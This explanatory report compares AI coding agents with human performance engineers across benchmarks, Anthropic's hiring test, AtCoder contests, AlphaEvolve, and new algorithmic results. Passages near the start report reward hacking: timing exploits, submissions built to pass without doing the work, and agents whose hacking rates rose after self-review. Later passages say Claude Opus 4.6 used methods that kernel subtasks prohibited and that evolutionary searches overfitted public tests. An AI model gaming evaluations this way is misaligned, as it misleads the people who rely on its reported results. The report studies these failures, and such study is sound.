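Results stored during one timing run can speed up the next, so Ma and colleagues start a new process for every measurement. However, a single measurement may call the workload several times. One of their pandas scripts calls it five times, so an answer stored on the first call could still make the other four take almost no time. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark of long coding tasks, builds the timing program itself and confirms that the function it times is the one the library really calls. Before release, its developers also tested their checks with submissions designed to pass without doing the work.

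Review is the only defence that can distinguish a narrow speedup from a shortcut, because reviewers can consider what users need. It is also the scarcest defence, since PERFOPT-Bench relied on one expert and most teams have none. Asking agents to review their own work is a poor substitute. When Zhao and colleagues had agents do this after each apparent improvement, the rate of reward hacking fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on the GPU kernels but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on a set of ten scheduling, packing and similar problems.

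## How do agents compare with people given the same problem and a time limit?

The benchmarks described so far compare an agent's work with a patch that an expert wrote earlier. A few tests instead give people and agents the same problem and time limit, and agents have quickly overtaken people on them. In late 2025 a Claude model matched the best two-hour score on Anthropic's hiring test for performance engineers. In July 2026 an OpenAI system beat some of the world's best competitive programmers in a two-day contest. But each of these tests provided a chosen problem and an automatic score, which performance engineers often don't have when they start a job.

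### Anthropic's hiring test

Hume, who leads work on Anthropic's performance team, designed the test after the company began buying AI chips faster than it could find people to write fast code for them. Candidates take it at home and may use AI tools. More than 1,000 people have completed it since early 2024, and dozens of them now work at Anthropic.

The test uses a simulated chip, written in Python and modelled loosely on Google's TPUs. The simulator counts clock cycles exactly, so the score has none of the noise found in timings on real machines. The chip also leaves more to the programmer than an ordinary processor does. The program has to move data into fast memory itself, and each instruction can contain several operations that different parts of the chip perform in the same cycle.

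The task is to speed up a routine that sends a batch of numbers down a binary tree. Mintlify's *Welcome to the Performance Challenge* explains that in each round, the program hashes each number and sends it left or right depending on whether the result is odd or even. A number that runs off the bottom returns to the top. The public version uses 256 numbers and 16 rounds, or 4,096 steps, according to Paradigm's *About the Anthropic Take-Home Challenge*. The unoptimised code takes 147,734 cycles, or about 36 per step.

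Four kinds of change account for most of the possible gain:

- **Vector instructions** can hash several of the numbers together.
- **Packing** puts operations that don't depend on each other into one instruction. The program can fetch the next number's node while it is still hashing the current number, so fewer parts of the chip sit idle.
- **Algebraic shortcuts** replace several operations with one. For example, adding a number to a copy of itself shifted left by 12 binary places is the same as multiplying it by 4,097.
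- **Memory layout** reduces the number of fetches from slow memory.

The hard part is fetching the nodes from memory. A program can hash a whole group of numbers together, but after a few rounds those numbers are at different nodes, and the program has to fetch each node from a different address. Most candidates stopped at this memory limit, as Claude Opus 4.5 did at first. Hume writes only that the solution exploits the structure of the problem. One way to do that is to keep the top of the tree in fast memory, since it has few enough nodes to fit.

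### How Claude outgrew two versions of the test

The first version of the test gave candidates four hours to speed up slow code on a multicore chip, and they had to find a bug before they could start. Scores seemed to predict performance at work. The top scorer in the first batch soon found a workaround for a compiler bug that was blocking a launch.

Hume estimated that by May 2025, more than half of the candidates would have scored higher by giving the whole task to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. He then tested an early version of Claude Opus 4, which beat almost every candidate's four-hour result.

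Hume started the second version at the point where Opus 4 began to struggle. According to Mintlify, the new starter code took 18,532 cycles, eight times as fast as the original. He also removed the multiple cores, which Claude could handle, added new features to the chip, and cut the limit to two hours. This version lasted several months, until Opus 4.5 passed Anthropic's hiring threshold in under an hour. By the end of the two hours, with a hint from Hume about the possible score, it had equalled the best human score for that time limit. The model did better in two hours in an internal harness that uses more computation on a problem.

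Some of Hume's colleagues suggested hiring only people who did much better than Claude could alone. He objected that Claude works so fast that a person trying to steer it would always be catching up, and might do best by just watching.

Hume's first idea for a replacement problem came from his own work: rearranging a table of data on a TPU without causing memory bank conflicts. Claude Opus 4.5 avoided the conflicts by rearranging the whole computation instead of the data, which Hume had not thought of. He changed the rules to prevent this, but the model solved the new version too once he gave it more time to reason. He concluded that he had picked a poor problem, because engineers have struggled with it on many kinds of chip and Claude had plenty of their work to draw on.

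The replacement that worked is much less like the job. It is a set of puzzles inspired by Zachtronics programming games, in which the player has a tiny, awkward instruction set and tries to use as few instructions as possible. Hume deliberately left out debugging tools, so candidates have to decide whether building some is worth the time. Opus 4.5 failed the first puzzle he tried, and colleagues who knew the puzzles less well than he did could still beat it on the others.

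### Later results on the public version

In January 2026 Anthropic released the original problem for anyone to try without a time limit. The Claude scores Hume listed were all well behind the fastest human solution.

Others have since published their own results. In *Trying auto-research with Anthropic's performance engineering take-home test*, Yi reports that OpenAI's Codex reached 1,347 cycles after about five short messages from him. He had told Codex to continue until it got below 1,000, but it kept stopping early and he had to type "keep going". In *Solving Anthropic's Original Performance Take-Home with OpenEvolve*, Dmytro had Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly modify its best programs. It reached 2,160 cycles in half an hour for about $3, then barely improved over the next two hours. Paradigm's public leaderboard for the problem lists several more results.

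| Cycles | Result | Time | Speedup over the original code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 147,734 | Original code | | 1× |
| 18,532 | Starter code of the two-hour version | | 8× |
| 2,164 | Claude Opus 4 | Many hours | 68× |
| 2,160 | Gemini 3 Pro, modifying its best programs | 30 minutes | 68× |
| 1,990 | GLM 5.2, one attempt | 3 hours | 74× |
| 1,790 | Claude Opus 4.5 in an ordinary session, about level with the best two-hour human score | 2 hours | 83× |
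| 1,579 | Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's harness | 2 hours | 94× |
| 1,548 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Many more than 2 hours | 95× |
| 1,487 | Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's harness | 11.5 hours | 99× |
| 1,404 | GLM 5.2, repeated attempts | 48 hours | 105× |
| 1,378 | Claude Opus 4.8, one attempt | 3 hours | 107× |
| 1,363 | Claude Opus 4.5 in an improved harness | Many hours | 108× |
| 1,347 | Codex, prompted by Yi | Not stated | 110× |
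| 999 | Claude Fable 5, one attempt | 4 hours | 148× |

At 999 cycles, the chip completes about four steps of the routine per cycle. This result uses 27% fewer cycles than the best Claude score in Hume's list, so the human lead he described in January may be gone. It is hard to be sure, because Hume gave no cycle count for the fastest human solution. Paradigm's leaderboard doesn't settle the question either, since its rules don't restrict AI use and a high-ranking account may have relied on a model.

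Paradigm warns that the model scores are single runs that others may not be able to reproduce. Opus 4.5 came out before Anthropic released the problem, but newer models may have been trained on other people's solutions, which weakens the test for them.

### Speed-up tasks measured in human hours

AI companies publish a system card with each major model, a report on its abilities and risks. Until mid-2026, Anthropic's cards included two tasks that tested how much a model could speed up code, with thresholds stated in hours of human work. One task used kernels, and the other used code that trains a small language model on an ordinary processor.

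In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic estimates that a 4× speedup on the kernel task represents about one hour of human effort, 200× about eight hours and 300× about 40 hours. On the training task, an expert's reference solution reached a 4× speedup, which Anthropic estimates represents four to eight hours of human effort. The card doesn't describe timing any engineers to arrive at these figures.

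The newest results come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards.

| Model | Kernel task, best speedup | Training task, average speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | | 3.95× |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | | 6.55× |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | | 16.45× |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 190× | 30.75× |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 399× | 60.81× |
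| Claude Opus 4.7 | 372× | 50.67× |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | | 32.64× |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 431× | 69.61× |
| Human effort, by Anthropic's estimate | 300× in about 40 hours | 4× in 4–8 hours |

On the training task, Claude went from just below the expert's reference solution to 17 times its speedup in about a year. Speedup doesn't rise in proportion to effort, so this doesn't mean that Mythos 5 did 17 times as much work as the expert. On the kernel task, Anthropic estimates that a person would need eight hours to reach a 200× speedup and another 32 to reach 300×. Nobody has estimated what speedup an expert would reach on the training task in a week, so Mythos 5's 69.61× can't be converted into hours of expert work.

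The kernel column also favours the models because it gives the best result of many attempts. Anthropic ran each evaluation 30 times for Opus 4.6, whereas an engineer who spends 40 hours on a problem gets one attempt. Opus 4.6 consistently used methods that two of the kernel subtasks prohibited, as Opus 4.5 had. Opus 4.6 also sometimes kept editing a program that already worked and introduced bugs late on.

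Opus 4.8 usually stopped after one round of further optimisation, so it scored well below Opus 4.7. Its strongest attempts, however, came close to Opus 4.7's.

All the training figures in the table come from a rerun in June 2026. Anthropic had found that its earlier runs used whichever type of processor the cloud provider assigned, so part of each score depended on the machine. On a fixed processor, Opus 4.7's score rose by 46% and Opus 4.5's hardly changed.

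Anthropic has now dropped these tasks because recent models have passed the highest human baselines on many of them, according to its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026). Anthropic also judges there that Mythos 5.1 is not close to replacing its research engineers, especially the senior ones. These claims can both be true if the tasks measure only a part of the job that models are unusually good at.

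METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, also found Mythos 5.1 especially strong on tasks with a clear, continuous measure of success and plenty of feedback. The model did markedly better than Fable 5 and Opus 5 on a restricted version of NanoGPT Speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR thinks Anthropic may have trained it on similar tasks. Mythos 5.1 was still below expert level on open-ended research and conceptual arguments, which depend more on judgement. In November, METR (2026) rated Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, mainly because of its results on the same speedrun.

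### AtCoder's heuristic contests

AtCoder, a Japanese company that runs programming competitions, holds contests on problems that are impractical to solve exactly. *ALE-Bench*, a benchmark built from 40 of these problems, gives the example of choosing a set of deliveries and planning a short route that makes every pickup before its drop-off. Contestants write programs to search for good solutions, and their scores depend on the quality of the solutions found.

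These contests therefore test the search for good solutions more than code tuning. Speed still matters, because processor time is limited and a faster program can try more candidate answers. But a contestant with a clever search method can beat one with faster code.

In May 2025 an agent from the Japanese company Sakana AI came 21st among more than 1,000 people in one of AtCoder's regular contests, according to the company's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems*. The annual final that summer was a harder test, in which finalists had ten hours to solve a single problem (AtCoder, *World Tour Finals 2025 Heuristic*, 2025). OpenAI entered a specially adapted model, which beat every human finalist except one, according to heise online's *AI loses in coding duel* (2025). The winner, a Polish programmer named Przemysław Dębiak and known as Psyho,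 finished about 9.5% ahead, according to GovTech's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025).

Sakana AI's agent won a regular contest on 14 December 2025, against 804 people. The problem was to plan production in a factory where some machines make apples and others make more machines. Sakana AI reports that the agent made 4,773 calls to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro in four hours, at a cost of about $1,300. The agent improved its plans by giving a value to machines that were not yet running, and by rebuilding large parts of the plan at once when small changes stopped helping. It also used ordinary performance engineering to speed up its search, writing a fast simulation of the factory and storing results it would need again.

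The problem's author, Hiroomi Nochide, had expected it to be difficult for language models. After reading the agent's logs, he still thought people had reasoned more accurately about one part of the problem, but no person could match the number of things the agent tried. Despite this win, the agent's results over all its contests would have placed it 66th among active users.

In July 2026 OpenAI's system beat the human contestants by a wide margin in AtCoder's annual final, although the organisers had picked a problem meant to suit people (Understanding AI, *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition*, 2026). The contest, *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026), set one problem over two days, with no submissions overnight, and offered a "Humanity Prevails Award" to anyone who won and beat OpenAI's system. Dębiak guessed that people would need at least a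 few more days to match the system's score, but stressed that this was very uncertain.

OpenAI's system also won the final for problems with exact answers. It solved all five problems and scored 8,300 points, against 4,300 for the best human, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). An OpenAI researcher said in the article that the model was comparable to GPT-5.6 and ran in a small harness that let it use more computation during the contest.

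### How the design of a contest affects the result

Anthropic's applicants include both experienced engineers and students straight from university, so beating the typical applicant, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did, is much easier than beating an expert. Matching the best two-hour score is much stronger evidence, because that score is the highest among many people. The AtCoder finalists are the strongest opponents, but they specialise in contest problems, and a good performance engineer might do badly in that final.

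A short time limit gives an agent a head start. The agent can also do more work than a person in the same number of hours, because it can run many attempts in parallel while a person works on one idea at a time. Hume chose a limit of two or four hours for the convenience of applicants, knowing that most real tasks take longer.

His two attempts at a replacement test are the best evidence that people have an advantage on unfamiliar problems, because the same person designed both and tried them on the same model. Claude solved the one that resembled published work but failed on the unfamiliar one. But he tested only one model, from 2025, and its successors are far stronger. The AtCoder organisers tried to favour people in 2026 and failed, and Nochide misjudged which problem would be hard for a model. Designers seem to find it increasingly hard to predict what agents can't do.

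Long time limits used to favour people more clearly. Opus 4.5 improved its score on the hiring problem by only 6% between two hours and 11.5, while the best human with unlimited time got much further. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026) studied this kind of slowdown on 134 long tasks, for which it estimates that experts needed 57.2 hours on average. Five agents worked on each task for 12 hours, and some continued for up to 72. Averaged over the tasks, an agent's best score after t hours followed the curve

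S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

Here S_max is the highest score the agent would ever reach, t_mid is the time it takes to reach half of that, and β sets how sharply the score rises around that point. If t_mid is two hours and β is 1, the agent reaches 50% of S_max after two hours, 67% after four and 86% after 12. More time keeps raising the score, but by less and less. A person who finds a better approach on the third day can therefore overtake an agent that is still refining its first one.

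The curve shows averages, and on single tasks agents sometimes stalled for hours and then improved suddenly. EdgeBench also found that one continuous run beat several fresh starts. Shetty and colleagues saw the reverse on GSO with older models, so newer agents may be better at using long sessions. Dębiak's guess about the 2026 final suggests that people would now need more time than the agent to catch up, whereas a year earlier he won when both had ten hours.

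Hume says the work left for Anthropic's engineers includes difficult debugging, designing systems, checking that they are correct, and making Claude's code simpler. This work doesn't suit a timed contest because, he says, it is hard to test objectively without a lot of time or shared knowledge of the project. That is also why nobody has published a fair comparison of an agent and a person on these tasks.

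## How well do agents improve algorithms and data structures?

Agents are good at replacing a slow standard method with a faster standard one, especially where a program uses a general-purpose tool on a narrow problem. In 2026 AI systems also found algorithms that specialists had missed, including one that most of them had thought impossible. The most celebrated of these algorithms take fewer steps in theory, but nobody seems to have used them to make a program faster yet.

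### Counting steps

Finding the duplicates in a list of 100,000 names by comparing every pair takes about 5 billion comparisons. A program can instead use a hash table, which calculates from each name where in memory that name belongs. The program looks up each name once. If the name is already in the table, it is a duplicate, and if not, the program adds it. This takes 100,000 lookups.

An engineer can establish all this by reading the code. On any processor, the work grows with the square of the list's length if the code has two nested loops over the list, and in proportion to the length if it has one loop with one lookup per item. Programmers write these growth rates as O(n²) and O(n), where n is the input size and the O means that constant factors are ignored. A language model can reason in the same way, and its training data contains many examples of this fix.

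However, the source code often doesn't show how large n gets or what users mean by a duplicate. A hash table finds only exact matches, so it would break a program that should treat "Smith" and "smith " as the same name, unless the programmer first puts every name into a standard form.

### Why fewer steps can take longer

Big O notation ignores how long each step takes. Suppose a comparison takes one nanosecond and a lookup takes 50, Dean and Ghemawat's estimate for a read from main memory.

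| Names in the list | Comparisons | Time | Lookups | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 0.045 microseconds | 10 | 0.5 microseconds |
| 100 | 4,950 | 5 microseconds | 100 | 5 microseconds |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 0.5 milliseconds | 1,000 | 0.05 milliseconds |
| 100,000 | 5 billion | 5 seconds | 100,000 | 5 milliseconds |

At 100,000 names, the hash table takes 50,000 times fewer steps but is only 1,000 times faster. At ten names it is 11 times slower, so a program that calls this routine millions of times on very short lists runs slower with the hash table.

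A method that does more arithmetic can also be faster because it suits the hardware. *NPU-Accelerated GNSS Signal Acquisition* (2026) measured this in satellite navigation, on an NPU, a chip designed to run neural networks. The program had to compute a Fourier transform, which turns a series of samples into the strengths of the frequencies in it. The usual method, the fast Fourier transform (FFT), works through many small stages, ten of them for 16,000 samples, while a cruder method uses two large matrix multiplications. The FFT needed only about an eighth of the arithmetic but took about 3.5 times as long, because an NPU is very fast at large matrix multiplications and slow at long chains of small steps.

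An agent that can run the program will notice a loss like this. An agent that reasons only from the source will not.

### AlgoTune: can an agent beat a library?

AlgoTune, a 2025 benchmark by Press, Amos and colleagues, tests algorithm choice more directly than GSO or SWE-fficiency. Each of its 154 tasks is a single well-defined problem with a baseline solution to speed up, often a call to an established numerical library. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which describes a newer version of the test set-up, reports that the problems come from mathematics, physics, computer science, signal processing, cryptography and graph algorithms. The set-up runs each solution ten times on each of 100 inputs, using eight processor cores. The score is the harmonic mean of the speedups over the baseline.

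There is no expert solution to compare with, so a score of 1× means the code is as fast as the baseline and does not directly show how it compares with an expert's. The harmonic mean gives the most weight to the tasks with the smallest gains, so the individual task results are more useful than the average.

Some of the newest results come from *SEDIMA* (2026), which studies whether a search system does better when it can remember lessons from earlier runs. Many of the low-level routines improved little, staying near 1×, while tasks involving graphs, optimisation, control and numerical methods gained much more. The best language model varied from task to task, so the pattern doesn't come from the strengths of one model.

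This split makes sense, because experts have tuned a library's low-level routines for decades and left little to improve, while a general-purpose solver applied to a narrow problem is much easier to speed up. One of the tasks with large gains, known as water filling, is to divide a fixed amount of transmission power among radio channels so that they carry as much data as possible. A general optimiser starts from a guess and improves it over many rounds, but the problem has a textbook solution that sorts the channels by noise and then works out how many of the noisiest to leave out.

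Another of these tasks is two-dimensional convolution, which slides a small grid of numbers over an image and adds up the products at every position. For an image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels and a grid of 100 by 100, the direct method takes about 10 billion multiplications. Engineers have known since the 1960s that they can instead take the Fourier transform of both, multiply the results point by point and transform back. That takes roughly 75 million steps, over 100 times fewer.

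### Inventing or recombining

In both examples, an agent can get a large gain by recognising the problem and recalling the right method. An expert who knows the textbook methods would find the same gains, so whether agents can go further matters for the comparison with experts.

*RL4RLA* (2026) includes a small test of AlgoTune's own agent on a set of least-squares problems, which ask for the values that best fit a large number of equations at once. The baseline was the solver in SciPy, a standard scientific library for Python. When there are far more equations than unknowns, randomised methods can be much faster. They mix the equations at random into a much smaller set, then either solve that set or use it to speed up an exact solution. The agent found only conventional solvers, none of which used randomness.

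These randomised methods are well documented, so the agent's failure looks like one of recall as much as invention. The evidence is weak, however, because the agent was a baseline for the researchers' own system to beat, and randomised methods help only on large problems. On small matrices, a conventional solver may have been the right choice.

### Algorithm changes in whole programs

A routine is easier to improve on its own than inside a program with thousands of other lines. *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 agents on 32 complete programs, most of them scientific applications from student supercomputing competitions. The agents had eight hours per program and could change anything from the algorithm to the compiler settings. A hidden check then ran each optimised program on new inputs, often larger than those the agent had seen.

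Each agent was scored on the average share of running time it saved, and a program that gave wrong results counted as zero. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 67.4%, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59.4%, and the best of the other agents, GPT-6.1 Sol, scored 49.2%. These scores depend on how well tuned each starting program was, so they don't measure how close the agents came to matching an expert.

The study makes one relevant comparison with people. Liu and colleagues wrote their own fast solver for one task, and it reached a speedup of 21.2–22.2×. An agent's solver reached 25.9–26.3×, about a fifth faster. Some of the gains on the benchmark come from peculiarities of the chosen input. In one task, the equations have a structure that lets a solver compute the answer directly instead of improving a guess step by step, as is usual. That speedup is real, but it wouldn't apply to most real problems because they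 lack that structure.

Liu and colleagues had a language model label the final programs from 476 runs by the kind of change the agent made. The runs came from five agents outside the leading group, on an earlier version of the benchmark. The most common kind, found in 225 runs, was changing the computation or reusing earlier results. Of those runs, 48.0% produced a correct program that was at least 1.25× faster, compared with 62.9% of runs that used parallelism or vector instructions.

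Liu and colleagues compared runs by the same model on the same program, with and without each kind of change, and found that the benefit was about the same. Changes to the computation added 8.0 percentage points to the score, and parallelism or vector instructions added 8.9. The difference in success rates probably has more to do with which programs suit which change than with agents being worse at algorithms.

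Another bottleneck can also hide most of the gain from a better algorithm. One of the programs simulates small quantum circuits, and an agent running DeepSeek-V4-Flash made it use a fast, exact simulator in more cases. This change alone made the program only about 1.5× faster, because it still spent most of its time loading libraries that the new simulator didn't need. Loading those libraries only when necessary, without the simulator change, made it 1.01× faster. Together, the two changes made it 9.6–9.7× faster. An agent that tested each change separately and kept only those with a clear speedup would have discarded the second.

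### How evolutionary search works

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, treats the search for a better algorithm as a form of breeding. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the process. A person writes the instructions, a working program to start from, and an evaluator, which is a program that scores any candidate. The system then repeats the same steps many times:

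1. It picks earlier programs from a database and puts them into a prompt.
2. A language model proposes a change to the code.
3. The system compiles the new program and runs the evaluator on it.
4. If the program is correct and scores well, it goes into the database, where later rounds can build on it.

AlphaEvolve keeps a variety of programs, because if it kept only the best one, every later attempt would resemble it and the search would soon get stuck. It can evolve several populations separately, or keep the best program of each type, such as the best short one and the best long one.

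People tend to underestimate the evaluator. AlphaEvolve improves whatever the evaluator measures, so users have to get that measure right. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of scientists who used AlphaEvolve, the experts spent many months working out which constraints and scores would lead it to valid solutions. Google has offered the system to all its cloud customers since July 2026, but they still have to supply the starting algorithm and the goals (Beyer, 2026).

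### What AlphaEvolve found

Matrix multiplication gives the clearest human baseline, because mathematicians have published the best known method for each size. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve tried 54 sizes, matched the best known result on 38 and beat it on 14.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The ordinary method takes 64. The previous record was 49, which comes from applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice. Large matrices can be split into blocks, and those blocks split again, so the saving repeats at every level. The table shows how many multiplications each method needs to multiply two 4096-by-4096 matrices if it splits them all the way down to single numbers.

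| Method | Multiplications | Growth with matrix size N |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.7 billion | N³ |
| Strassen (1969) | 13.8 billion | N^2.807 |
| AlphaEvolve (2025) | 12.2 billion | N^2.792 |

The gain over Strassen is about 12%, counting only multiplications. Methods like these need extra additions and move data in awkward patterns, which programmers try to avoid in fast code. The fastest matrix multiplication program in MIT's performance engineering course, which ran in 0.39 seconds, used the ordinary method.

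AlphaEvolve has had more practical success on rules of thumb inside large systems. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that it helped find better cache replacement policies, which decide what data to remove when a cache is full, in two days, when this had previously taken people months of concentrated effort. The comparison probably overstates AlphaEvolve's advantage, since the two days may not include the time people spent building the evaluator. Google's engineers would also have needed a good cache simulator before either approach could work.

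### What the searches spend their time on

Several teams have published open systems that work like AlphaEvolve. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examines 121 recorded runs of four of them, with five language models and 100 rounds per run. The tasks were six mathematical constructions and ten contest problems from ALE-Bench. All 16 tasks are scored on the quality of the solution rather than the speed of the program, so the study is more informative about finding methods than about tuning code.

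A language model sorted every edit into one or more of nine types. Adjusting numerical constants was by far the most common, but the edits most likely to raise the score were calling an outside library, making the code more efficient, and changing the program's overall structure. The model's labels agreed well with those of human checkers, except for the outside-library category.

About 30% of the lines that the systems added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier in the same run. The winning program was usually four to six edits away from the starting one, and most of the 100 rounds did not lead to it. This waste is affordable when a round takes a few minutes and costs a few cents.

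The final scores were also less reliable than they looked. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored the contest programs on the private tests that AtCoder uses for its official results. Two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of their problems. On one problem, OpenEvolve's changes gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests. ShinkaEvolve's changes to the same problem lost 1,610, even though its score on the public tests had gone up.

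These agents can find new structure, but much of their work is retuning. Pelleriti and colleagues used models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6, and stronger models may waste less.

### New algorithms for the Fourier transform and multiplication

In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI's models proved results that can't be put down to recall, because the answers weren't known.

| Problem | Best known before | Result in late 2026 |
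|---|---|---|
| Fourier transform of n samples, October | n log n | n (log n)^(1−ε), with ε = 10⁻¹³ |
| Fourier transform of n samples, November | n log n | About n √(log n), and no method can do better |
| Multiplying two n-bit integers | n log n | n (log n)^(1−ε), with ε = 2⁻¹⁸² |
| Multiplying two N-by-N matrices | About N^2.37 | N^2.25, and no method can do better |

For a million samples, computing a Fourier transform directly takes a trillion steps, and the FFT, which dates from 1965, takes about 20 million. The October result divides the FFT's step count by log n to the power of 10⁻¹³. Here log n (base 2) is about 20, so the saving is less than a hundred-thousandth of one step. Halving the steps would require a signal with so many samples that the base-2 logarithm of their number had about three trillion digits. Cook (2026), in *Faster Fourier Transform*, calls the result amazing but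 says it has no practical value for now.

The integer result looks even smaller, but mathematicians judge it by how the gain grows with n. *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* (Harvey, 2026) is a reaction by one of the two people who set the previous record, which most specialists had believed could not be beaten. All the human progress between 1971 and 2021 removed a factor of log log n, which is between four and five for a million-bit number. Harvey considers the new gain enormous by comparison, since (log n)^ε eventually outgrows log log n however small ε is. He also reports that after two weeks of hard work, with Claude Fable 5.1 explaining the paper proposing the algorithm, he understood only a small part of it. An engineer maintaining a library built on such a method would have the same problem.

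### Where the impractical size comes from

*What AI math is like* (Vitalik, 2026) explains fast multiplication using 1234 × 5678. The program treats each number as a row of digits, takes the Fourier transform of both rows, multiplies them point by point and transforms the result back. This gives the column totals 5, 16, 34, 60, 61, 52 and 32, and carrying the tens turns them into 7,006,652. Multiplying by hand takes 16 digit products, while the Fourier method takes eight point-by-point products and three transforms. The Fourier method is slower for numbers this short but faster for very long ones, and faster transforms speed it up further.

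The new algorithm keeps this plan but computes the transform differently. It arranges the values in a grid with many dimensions, each with a prime length. For example, fifteen values fit a three-by-five grid. The algorithm carries out matching steps along all dimensions at once, whereas an ordinary program would transform one dimension at a time. Combining the steps this way turns them into a simpler operation called a Walsh transform. When there are very many Walsh transforms to do at once, the algorithm can share a little work between them.

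That small saving appears only when the grid has many dimensions. The method can use each prime only once, so a grid with ten dimensions needs at least 2 × 3 × 5 × … × 29 values, or about 6.5 billion. Computer scientists call such algorithms "galactic" because they would help only on inputs too large to exist. Vitalik thinks most of the recent AI results are galactic.

The way of sharing work between transforms is new, but several other parts are not. The prime-length transforms use methods by Charles Rader and Leo Bluestein from around 1970, and the paper builds directly on the 2021 algorithm by Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven. Invention is therefore hard to separate from recombination here, though people often ask which of the two AI does. Human mathematicians also work largely from existing parts.

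### Could the November result make a library faster?

The November result is a much bigger improvement, because it reduces the exponent of the logarithm from 1 to ½. For a million samples, the base-2 logarithm is about 20 and its square root is about 4.5, so at best the method would take between a quarter and a fifth as many steps as the FFT.

Maier (2026) explains in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* why that gain may never appear in practice. The proof covers only the number of weighted sums of two numbers that a program computes. It leaves out moving data, which takes most of the time in real Fourier libraries. The weights may be enormous, or so sensitive that rounding errors ruin the answer. The paper containing the proof gives no constant factor or implementation, and there seem to be no published timings of a program based on any of these results. If the constant is 5 or more,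 the FFT is still better at a million samples.

The result for matrices is similar. *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) calls the exponent of matrix multiplication a central mystery of the study of algorithms since the late 1960s. An algorithm that took N^2.25 steps with a constant factor of 1 would multiply two 4096-by-4096 matrices in 134 million steps, about 500 times fewer than the ordinary method, but nobody expects the constant to be close to 1.

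An algorithm with a better published bound is not necessarily a faster program, and much of a performance engineer's job is turning such algorithms into fast code. That work remains to be done for these results. Agents could attempt it, since a Fourier transform is easy to check and to time. A small speedup at realistic input sizes would be better evidence of performance engineering skill than another improvement in the exponent.

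### Data structures

There is little evidence on data structures, because none of the studies above reports how often agents choose a better data structure, as distinct from a better algorithm. SWE-fficiency groups the two together, and Accelerate Bench has only a broad category for changes to the computation. Chen and colleagues separated them for the 66 tasks on which no agent matched the expert. The expert changed the algorithm on 31 of these tasks, and the best agent patch took the same approach on 21 of the 31. The expert changed a data structure on only one of the 66.

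This is partly because changes to algorithms and data structures often come together. In the search for duplicates, a hash table makes the faster algorithm possible, so a labeller could put that change in either category.

The closest thing to a separate result comes from Spanner, Google's distributed database. Spanner uses a log-structured merge tree, which collects new data in memory, writes it to disk in sorted files, and merges those files in the background. Merging too often rewrites the same data repeatedly, while merging too rarely slows reads because the database has to search more files. Google DeepMind reports that AlphaEvolve refined the rules for when to merge, which cut the ratio of data written to data users asked to store by 20%.

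AlphaEvolve's gain is useful, but it only tuned a data structure that Google's engineers had already chosen. Choosing a structure requires knowing how often users read, write, search and delete, and agents and engineers can learn little of this from a single slow script. A fair test would give both the same program with two different mixes of operations and check whether they chose a different structure for each.

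## How well do agents handle parallelism, memory layout and machine-level tuning on CPUs?

Agents now write parallel and vectorised code that sometimes beats mature libraries, if they can run it on the target machine. They do less well when the gain depends on how data moves through memory, and much worse on processors with little public code or documentation. Most of this work is done in C, C++, Rust or assembly, the languages in which early agents were weakest.

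### Python and the languages beneath it

The expert changed only Python on 42 of GSO's 102 tasks and also changed lower-level code, usually C or C++, on the other 60. In 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini matched the expert on 21.4% of the Python-only tasks and 4.0% of the others, with ten attempts per task.

Part of the problem was that some agents avoided low-level code. Shetty and colleagues found that o4-mini did not edit C and C++ files in 40% of the cases where the expert had. When asked to speed up a NumPy function that subtracts values at chosen positions, it scrolled through the C source and then wrote a Python replacement. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did edit low-level code, sometimes where the expert had not needed to. In the image library Pillow, it got the memory addresses wrong and crashed the program.

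Deng and colleagues published the same split for GPT-5.1, after removing shortcuts. Their harness, PerfAgent, profiles the Python and C code after each submission and has the agent try again, up to five times.

| Agent | Python-only tasks (42) | Tasks with lower-level code (60) |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini in OpenHands, best of ten attempts | 21.4% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.1 in OpenHands | 31.0% | 11.7% |
| GPT-5.1 in PerfAgent | 50.0% | 31.7% |

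The Python score was about five times the lower-level score for o4-mini, but only 1.6 times for GPT-5.1 in PerfAgent. GPT-5.1 edited low-level code on 48% of tasks in PerfAgent and 31% in OpenHands, compared with 59% for the experts. Much of the earlier gap between the two scores seems to have come from agents not looking at the code beneath Python. The newest models have probably narrowed it further, since Claude Opus 4.7 solves about twice as many GSO tasks as GPT-5.1 does in OpenHands. The difference between the two scores is only a rough guide to machine-level skill, though, because a patch in C may just contain a better algorithm.

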